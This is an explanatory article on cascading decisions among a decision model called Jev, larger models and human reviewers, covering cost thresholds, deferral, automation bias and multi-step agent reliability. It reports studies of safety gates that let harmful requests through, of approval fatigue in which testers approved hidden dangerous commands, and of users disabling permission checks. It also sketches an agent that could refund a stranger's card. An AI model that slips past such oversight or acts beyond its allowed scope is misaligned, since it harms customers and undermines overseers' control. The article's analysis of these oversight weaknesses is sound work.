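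The first model can also be wrong too often when it is confident. When the program used Laya's answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sent the other cases to Jev, spending on Jev fell by 45%, but accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.7%. About a quarter of Laya's confident answers were wrong. Per million decisions, the program saved $16 and made about 60,000 more mistakes.

### What Li's audit found

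Li had at first reported much better savings, then recalculated every figure from the raw outputs. Four mistakes had changed the advice to developers:

- The safety gate's saving of 23.9% left out the cost of Jev.
- Li had reported the accuracy of the retrieval gate, 45% to 58%, as the accuracy of the whole system. In fact 97.9% of the answerable questions still reached the language model.
- Li had chosen thresholds on the same cases used to test them. With separate cases, a threshold meant to miss 5% missed up to 17% in unlucky splits, and the safety gate let through at least one extra harmful request in 47% of splits.
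- Harmless text seemed to set off more false alarms about attacks when it came from a tool than when it came from a user. The texts were short user queries, which look odd as the content of an email, for instance. With 120 passages of the kind that tools really return, Jev raised no false alarms in either case.

An earlier bug left the user's request out of the cases about tool use. Jev scored 31% with the bug and 78.7% without it. Two other suspected problems proved harmless. For example, Jev's high score on choosing tools did not depend on the wrong tools being obviously wrong. When Li replaced the wrong tools with ones more similar to the correct tool, Jev still got 98.9% right in cases where only one tool was suitable.

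The four main mistakes were in the calculations and test design, and Jev's and Laya's answers were scored correctly in the cases involved. Published savings figures for other gates could easily contain the same errors, especially where a vendor reports only the share of calls avoided. Li's own figures are also limited, because a language model wrote the reference answers for the safety review, and they agreed with the original labels on only 72.8% of the requests.

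### Discarding cases instead of escalating them

The recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill also runs Jev before a second model, but drops the 4,000 lowest-scoring candidates for each role. A cascade would send candidates with uncertain scores to the second model, whereas here a good candidate with a low score never reaches it, however uncertain the score was.

TypeSafe reports that replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev cut the cost of this stage from about 76 to 9 cents per 1,000 candidates, according to AI Engineer. In a test on 150 past roles, Jev's shortlists contained 94.6% of the candidates hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's contained 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev would have dropped about one in 19 of these candidates. The true share could be higher, because managers presumably never saw most of the people the earlier process had rejected. Jev saves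 about $4 per role, so Jack & Jill could afford to send a few hundred borderline candidates to the second model as well.

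## Passing uncertain cases to a person

A stronger model can settle many of the refund desk's doubtful tickets for about a cent each. A member of staff should still decide when the model is uncertain, when a mistake would be very expensive or impossible to undo, or when a person has to be accountable for the decision.

Of these three reasons, a probability measures only uncertainty. Suppose a customer asks for a $5,000 refund, and the model gives the request a 0.99 probability of being valid. One such refund in a hundred would be wrong, so paying without a review loses $50 on average, while a review costs $2. The probability does not reflect the size of the payment, so the developer has to code a separate rule for it, such as requiring staff approval for refunds above a certain amount. The developer can also make the action easier to undo. If the program holds large refunds for a day before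 sending the money, mistakes cost less and fewer refunds need a review.

Someone would still need to be answerable for decisions even if the model were always right. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the coding agent Claude Code work on his own code without asking permission, but checks each review it writes for him of other teams' code before it goes out. The agent may be just as accurate in those reviews, but his colleagues will hold him responsible for what it writes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), responsibility requires a human who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A manager who approves a refund without time to read the ticket does not meet that standard.

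### When the reviewer can be wrong too

The cost rule gave a threshold of 0.96 for refunds on the assumption that reviewers are always right. Suppose they are wrong on 3% of the tickets they receive, and that their mistakes also cost $50. A review then costs $2 in staff time and another $1.50 in expected mistakes, so the program should act when

(1 − p) × 50 < 2 + 0.03 × 50, which means p > 1 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.93

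The ticket with a probability of 0.93 in the first refund example is therefore exactly at the break-even point. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of tickets, the threshold would fall to 0.86.

As with a stronger model, the reviewer's error rate must be measured on the escalated tickets, which are harder than average. If a reviewer who gets 97% of all tickets right gets 12% of the doubtful ones wrong, a review costs $8 and the threshold falls to 0.84. A ticket with a probability of 0.90 costs $5 if the program acts, compared with $3.50 if the reviewer gets 3% of such tickets wrong and $8 if the reviewer gets 12% wrong. The right choice therefore depends on the reviewer's error rate on escalated tickets, which few companies measure.

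In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested how imperfect reviewers affect the results of a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. A missed warm day carried the same penalty as 100 reviews, so the program sent 44% of days to a simulated reviewer, although the model was right on 93% of those days. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases reviewed. A reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. But even a reviewer with only 70% accuracy lowered the total penalty by about a quarter, because missed warm days were penalized so heavily.

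### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Using a single threshold assumes that every reviewer is equally good at every kind of ticket. Learning to defer instead compares the model with the person on each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary threshold would send these uncertain cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the ordinary rule with a fixed penalty for each referral.

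Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when only the number of mistakes matters. The program should defer if

P(the person is right | the case) ≥ the highest probability of any answer

To learn the rule, they train a model with one extra output, "defer", next to the ordinary answers:

1. Each training example contains a case, the right answer and the person's answer.
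2. Training always raises the score of the right answer.
3. It also raises the score of "defer", but only if the person got that example right.
4. On a new case, the program defers if "defer" has the highest score.

At the refund desk, a review also costs $2, so it pays only if the reviewer is at least four percentage points more likely to be right. In this invented example, the last column shows what a review saves on average:

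| Ticket | Model right | Reviewer right | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long complaint that never mentions money | 0.80 | 0.97 | $6.50 |
| Badly translated message | 0.80 | 0.75 | −$4.50 |
| Charge for two licences, with the contract visible only to staff | 0.95 | 0.995 | $0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.93, the workflow would send both tickets at 0.80 to staff and handle the one about the licences automatically. It would be better to handle the badly translated message automatically and send the licence question to someone who can open the contract.

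Reviewers may well do worse on the cases passed to them than on other cases. A message that is vague to a model is often vague to a person too, and careful reading can't supply details the customer left out. People do better than the model mainly when they have information or experience that it lacks.

A customer of a hosted model such as Jev cannot add a "defer" output to it. The customer can instead train a small second model on past reviews to predict how likely staff are to be right on a ticket, and compare that estimate with Jev's calibrated probability. Mozannar and Sontag object that this approach stops the first model from specialising in cases that people find hard, but this matters less here because the customer cannot retrain Jev.

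Handing the whole decision to a person can also discard useful information from the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine has one piece of evidence and the expert has another. Each alone is right half the time, so it makes no difference which one decides, but a predictor that combines both pieces does better. The refund program could likewise ask a staff member one factual question, such as whether the customer also phoned, add the reply to the state and run the model again.

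### Fifty hours of review a day

Suppose a large support operation makes 10,000 decisions a day and defers 15% of them to staff. At two minutes each, the 1,500 reviews take 50 hours, more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts. The number of doubtful tickets changes from day to day. The next table compares a fixed threshold with a fixed budget, under which staff review the 1,500 most doubtful tickets each day.

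| Day | Tickets below the threshold | Work with a fixed threshold | Result of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 800 | 27 hours | 700 reviews that cost more than they save |
| Normal | 1,500 | 50 hours | The same as the threshold |
| Service outage | 3,000 | 100 hours | 1,500 doubtful answers go through unchecked |

A threshold controls only the risk of each automatic answer, and a review budget controls only the reviewers' workload. A sensible compromise is to treat the budget as a maximum and send reviewers fewer tickets when the rest aren't worth reviewing.

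When there are too few review places for every uncertain ticket, the program should rank tickets by how much money a review is expected to save instead of by confidence. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and wrongly closing an account costs $400. A closure at 0.98 confidence then has an expected loss of $8, while a refund at 0.90 has an expected loss of $5, so the closure should get the last place even though the model is more confident about it. Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking minimises the total cost for any review budget, provided the estimated savings are correct, and that each additional place saves no more than the one before.

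A ranking works for a batch of tickets, but a live program has to decide on each ticket as it arrives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to the queue by including in the cost of a review the delay it causes for everyone behind it. With an empty queue, a $2 review and a $50 mistake give the usual threshold of 0.96. If one more ticket causes delays worth $3, the review costs $5 and the threshold falls to 0.90. In tests on medical exam questions, counting the delay made no difference when the reviewers kept up, but mattered a great deal when a queue built up. The method assumes that experts are always right, so it would need an extra term to account for tired reviewers.

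Tiredness can make reviewers much less accurate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their program therefore tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and defers to that person less when the answers get worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, count how many cases the person has handled and keep the total within a set range. Both methods beat versions that ignored fatigue, but the tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed chosen curves. A support desk could get some of the benefit by limiting how long anyone reviews without a break.

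### When people check an AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and the experiments support this.

One of the largest effects of wrong suggestions on reviewers comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.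 The correct suggestions at the start may have led the radiologists to trust the AI more than they would trust a real product, but a model that is usually right creates trust in the same way.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The group given the errors scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

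In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but its wrong estimates led them to abandon initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

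People can also trust a model too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Reviewers like these at the refund desk would overturn some of the model's correct answers.

Part of the difference may come from how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the figures they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to mark them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI found more errors. Staff who can approve a case with one click but must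 fill in a form to refuse it are therefore likely to approve too many.

None of these experiments used a typed decision model. Participants saw advice on every case, whereas a workflow with a threshold sends reviewers mainly the uncertain cases. Reviewers who know this may trust the model's answer less, but they may also assume that the cases they don't see were decided correctly.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

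Coding agents provide the most direct evidence on frequent small approvals. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts.

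That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and secretly replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

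The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also wanted to replace the prompts with its classifier. However, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue, and the gap is probably too wide for low stakes to explain all of it. Human review on top of the classifier would have added very little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

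Too many prompts also lead people to turn off review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands and are more interesting to review, and the user can see what they are for. For the refund desk, this suggests asking staff about a few consequential payments instead of every step that leads to them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

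### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs the whole ticket, including any message the harness cut to save space, and the information the model lacked, such as the contract. The screen should also show the company's rule and what will happen after each answer. For example, a person reviewing a refund request should know if answering "yes" will send $5,000 to a new bank account.

The order of information also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary influenced their opinions more when they saw it first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The refund program could ask the reviewer for an answer first and reveal the model's answer only if the two differ,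 which would add time only to the cases where a second look is most useful.

Withholding all help from reviewers would be a mistake. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check the documents in court cases that the defendant has not contested. The assistant's help included citations, and reviewers who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. A pointer to the relevant passage saves the reviewer a search and is easy to check.

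A typed decision model cannot supply a written reason. Jev's answer may show the reviewer that "refund" got 0.62 and "explanation" 0.38, but not which sentence in the ticket led to those scores. Developers can ask extra questions, such as whether the ticket mentions a duplicate charge, and show the reviewer those answers too. The extra answers are the reasons for the decision if the code calculates it from them, but they are only additional judgements if Jev answers the main question separately, because it evaluates each question in isolation.

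A language model can write an explanation, but evidence that this helps is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no advice | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
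|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, perhaps because radiologists could find the step that went wrong. But part of its lead may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the plain format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where the advice was equally good in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Typed decision models could have the same problem as the list of five diagnoses, because a ranked list can look thorough even when its top option is wrong.

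However, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit less experienced doctors gained from AI suggestions, and that adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

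These results may differ because explanations help when the reader can easily check them. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. At the refund desk, a language model should therefore quote the customer's sentence and the clause of the refund policy that it applied. A fluent paragraph about the customer's likely intentions would be harder to check and could easily persuade a tired reviewer.

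### Reviewing confident answers at random

Even a perfect reviewer can't catch mistakes in tickets that the program never sends. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) replayed past cases with a confidence cut-off. The predictions that one model kept included 46 malignant findings that it had classified as benign. A report that left out these errors would have made fewer referrals look like a saving.

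Saketos and colleagues point out that a program learns the right answer only for the cases it defers. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews at some confidence level, the program stops deferring such cases and gets no more evidence that could correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy. Their method assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, so the program keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

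A simpler remedy is the random sample of automatic answers that the desk already needs to check calibration. Suppose the large support operation settles 8,500 tickets a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A random 2% sample contains 170 tickets, which staff can review in less than six hours. The sample catches only one or two of the 85 mistakes, but it is useful for measuring the error rate. Over five days, staff would expect to find eight or nine mistakes among 850 sampled tickets. If the true rate had risen to 3%, they would expect about 26, an increase that would be hard to overlook.

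The program can sample a larger share of high-stakes actions, such as one in ten account closures. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer then has to weight each audited ticket by how many tickets it represents.

Audits work best if reviewers cannot recognise them. If staff know that the model was 99% confident, they may approve its answer for that reason, and the audit will measure their trust in the model. The audited tickets should arrive in the ordinary queue with the model's answer hidden. A second person can independently review a few of them, and the developer can add old tickets with known answers. These two checks also measure how often the reviewers are wrong, which is an input to the cost rule.

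### What EU law requires

EU law can require a person to be involved however confident the model is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A decision about a small refund would rarely have legal or similarly significant effects, but refusing someone a job or a loan could.

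Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the law took effect three days later and postponed the human oversight requirement along with the other high-risk duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

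A recruiter in the EU who drops candidates based only on a model's score, as in Jack & Jill's first filter, may therefore already have duties under the GDPR, and would probably have more under the AI Act from December 2027.

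## Reliability over a chain of decisions

At the refund desk, a run is everything the workflow does for one ticket. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one run in five contains a mistake. Deferrals add up in the same way. If each step passes 2% of its cases to a person, the chance that a run finishes without stopping is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of runs have to wait for someone.

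| Steps in a run | No mistakes, 99% right per step | No mistakes, 99.9% right per step | At least one stop, 2% deferred per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 86.7% |

To keep 99% of 20-step runs free of mistakes, each step would have to be right 99.95% of the time. Each step could defer only about 0.26% of its cases if no more than 5% of runs are to stop. Raising a threshold reduces mistakes but increases deferrals, so removing a step often helps more than tuning its threshold.

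### Mistakes that come together

In practice, mistakes at different steps are related. If the model sends the double charge to technical support, the code loads device logs instead of the payment history, and the model answers the next questions from a state that omits the second charge. Answers based on the same state can also be wrong for the same reason. If the harness has cut the customer's last message, the model may misjudge both what the customer wants and how urgent it is.

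These effects concentrate mistakes in fewer runs. If each of the 20 steps is wrong in 1% of runs, the share of flawless runs could range from 80%, if no two mistakes fall in the same run, to 99%, if the mistakes at every step fall in the same 1% of runs. Similarly, if each step defers in 2% of runs, deferrals could stop from 2% to 40% of runs. A vague ticket will probably cause several deferrals, so it makes sense to collect the doubtful questions and ask a person once.

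A run can also succeed despite a mistake. If the model wrongly reports a double charge, the code finds only one payment and stops the refund. A payment to the wrong account is much harder to correct, so the checks should come before any payment.

For the same reasons, a developer cannot multiply a model's probabilities to estimate whether a run will succeed. Suppose the program asks three questions about each of 100 tickets. The model gives every answer a probability of 0.90, and 90 of the 100 answers to each question are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on each question. The product is 0.9³ = 0.73. But if the model gets all three questions wrong on the same ten shortened tickets, 90 tickets have three right answers. If it gets each question wrong on a different ten tickets, only 70 do. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula can calculate the right figure from them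 alone.

To get a calibrated estimate, a developer needs finished runs whose outcomes someone has checked. The developer can then score each run by the product of its step probabilities, or by the lowest of them, and measure how often runs with a given score end well. Each run supplies only one label, however many steps it has.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Reliability studies therefore also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, takes pass^k from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools.

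If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, pass^k is pᵏ, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes. But some tasks are harder than others, so two agents that both succeed in 70% of attempts can have different pass^8 scores. An agent with a 70% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. An agent that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.70. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task. It also cites research in which more capable agents were not always correspondingly more reliable.

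*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports how often language models completed its tasks in eight separate runs:

| Model | Average over single runs | All 4 runs succeed | All 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

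Opus 5.5 solved 44% of the tasks on all eight attempts and 87% at least once, so it solved 43% on some attempts but not others. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 5% of them every time. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but of the two, only Gemini had tasks that it solved every time.

The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can widen greatly with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts, behind four other models, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 46.9%, the second highest after Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. A developer who retries a demonstration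 until it works therefore learns little about how reliably the agent will work for customers.

Retrying does not fix every failure. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred on each attempt. More reasoning may help when results vary between attempts. On the single questions of *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 94.9% at low effort and got 90.7% right on all four tries. At its highest effort, those figures rose to 97.8% and 97.5%.

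### Decision models in control of a task

A bounded model can run a whole task if the harness turns every possible action into an option. In *System1-Arena*, Chen and colleagues built 138 such environments, including web pages, text adventures, coding tasks, robots and driving. At each step, the harness describes the situation and the history, the model picks an action, and the harness carries it out. The success rates below are equally weighted averages over the 127 environments with a clear definition of success. The middle column shows accuracy on separate, recorded agent steps.

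| Model | Single steps | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, readout | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, readout | 68.9% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, brief reasoning | 65.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, readout | 67.8% | 5.7% |
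| Four small decision models | 34.2% to 46.4% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

The small decision models did very badly, probably more because of their size than their typed output, since the open language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also scored below 6%. Vega did as well as Qwen3.8-27B, the model it comes from, and Microsoft-Decision-1 scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-6 Luna scored six points lower when it used the Decisions API.

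Jev, Vega and Qwen3.5-9B had the same accuracy on single steps but very different success on whole tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a whole task because a wrong action changes every later state, whereas each recorded step starts from a fixed state. The step scores are also not quite comparable, because Jev and Vega lost points for leaving recorded questions unanswered but answered almost every question in the whole tasks.

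The top score of 32.9% is not the limit for language models, because the researchers did not run the strongest reasoning models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, in these environments. The average also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Forty of the 127 environments are versions of one puzzle game, Baba Is AI, and Jev never won most of them. Only one environment involves customer service, and in it Jev resolved 91% of 114 telecom cases by picking from 43 tools and then choosing each tool's inputs from a list. Jev did not have to talk to a customer, but this task is still much closer to the refund desk than a puzzle game is.

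*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* gives more detail on how such runs fail. Besides its 37 datasets, it includes five tasks that each require a sequence of decisions. The two language models again answered by readout, without reasoning. The last column shows the results of a hand-written expert, a solver or the best possible strategy.

| Task | Jev 1.13 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 E4B | Reference |
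|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld), completed | 35.1% | 54.5% | 6.7% | 90.3% |
| Text games (TextWorld), completed | 42.2% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Missions on a grid (BabyAI-Text), completed | 20.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Blackjack, hands won | 42.6% | 41.2% | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Crossing slippery ice (FrozenLake), goal reached | 13.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 74.8% |

The blackjack row understates the difference between the models because luck decides most hands. Jev chose the best action in 90% of its decisions and Gemma in 78%. The current cards show everything that matters in blackjack, and Jev handles that kind of decision well.

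Jev did much worse when it had to learn from earlier steps. In the household tasks, 44.7% of its steps repeated one of the previous two with the same result, compared with 27.2% for Qwen and 1.8% for the expert. Jev once repeated a useless action 46 times in a row, although the request listed every earlier attempt. On the grid, it kept walking into obstacles. Adding instructions that included advice against repeating useless actions raised its success rate only from 20.8% to 25.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

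Jev's good calibration on single questions also did not extend to chains of decisions. Its calibration error was 0.028 on the Choice datasets, but 0.247 on the household tasks and 0.469 on the grid, measured against the expert's action. Part of the household error arises because the expert searches rooms in a fixed order, although another order would also work. But on the ice, Jev gave its right and wrong moves almost the same average probability, 0.70 and 0.69, so a probability threshold would not have filtered out the wrong ones. In blackjack, however, 99.9% of the choices to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90 were the best ones.

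When the researchers stated the consequences of each option, by listing the squares where each move across the ice could end, Jev's share of best moves rose from 32.0% to 62.4%. They conclude that the harness should track what has already happened. At the refund desk, the code could remove an action that has just failed, and describe an option as "pay $29 to a card that is not on this customer's account" instead of "issue refund".

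### Three designs for the refund desk

Suppose again that a customer complains about a double charge and says the second charge went to a card they have never owned, a case no developer planned for.

A language model that controls the whole run receives the ticket, the refund policy and a set of tools, and chooses every action, including when to stop. It could recognise possible fraud, look for other charges to the same card and alert the right team. It could also refund the stranger's card, and the next customer with the same problem might get different treatment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (consistency of 0.87 out of 1), but the inputs they gave the tools varied more (0.69). For a payment tool, those inputs include the amount and the account, so code should take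 both from the company's records.

Language models also skip steps they can carry out. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on simulated aircraft emergencies, running each task three times per model. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps missing from failed runs appeared in another run of the same task.

Fixed code with a bounded model at each branch does not skip steps and needs fewer judgements. In the original refund workflow, the model only decides whether the customer wants a refund, and code does the rest. If the model is right 99% of the time, 99% of runs are correct, apart from errors in the code or the records. But the code has no branch for an unknown card. When a ticket involves one, the model correctly classifies it as a refund request, the code finds two charges below the limit, and the program issues the refund. This will happen with every such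 ticket until a developer adds a check that the card belongs to the customer, although an "other" option may send some of them to a person instead.

In the remaining design, a language model plans the work and a bounded model checks each important step before the code carries it out. Suppose a run has five such steps and the planner has a 3% chance of getting each one wrong. The check stops 80% of the wrong steps and 2% of the right ones, and a person resolves every stop correctly. If errors are independent, the share of runs with a mistake falls from 14% to 3%, but 20% of runs stop at least once, and almost half of the stops are false alarms.

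The real benefit could be smaller, because language models often repeat a decision model's confident mistakes. The planner may treat the stranger's card as a sign of fraud. If it does not, the check "Does the customer want a refund?" will let the payment through. Only a question about fraud or card ownership could stop it, and somebody has to think of that question in advance.

A bounded model that chooses among a planner's suggestions also depends on the quality of those suggestions. In one coding environment in *System1-Arena*, the list of actions included a correct fix written in advance, and Jev resolved 40% of 40 software faults. When GPT-4.1 mini, an older language model, wrote the suggestions, Jev resolved 12%.

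Levy and colleagues do the reverse, using a trained classifier for the routine choice of tools inside an agent and a language model when the classifier's confidence is low. That confidence separates right from wrong decisions fairly well (AUROC 0.88). Of these studies, their small live test comes closest to a direct comparison of designs, but it replaced only one decision.

For refunds, fixed code is the best starting point, because most tickets follow a few known patterns and a wrong payment is expensive. A language model can investigate the other tickets, as long as it cannot send money. If it finds that a stranger's card received the charge, it can record the evidence and pass the ticket to the fraud team.
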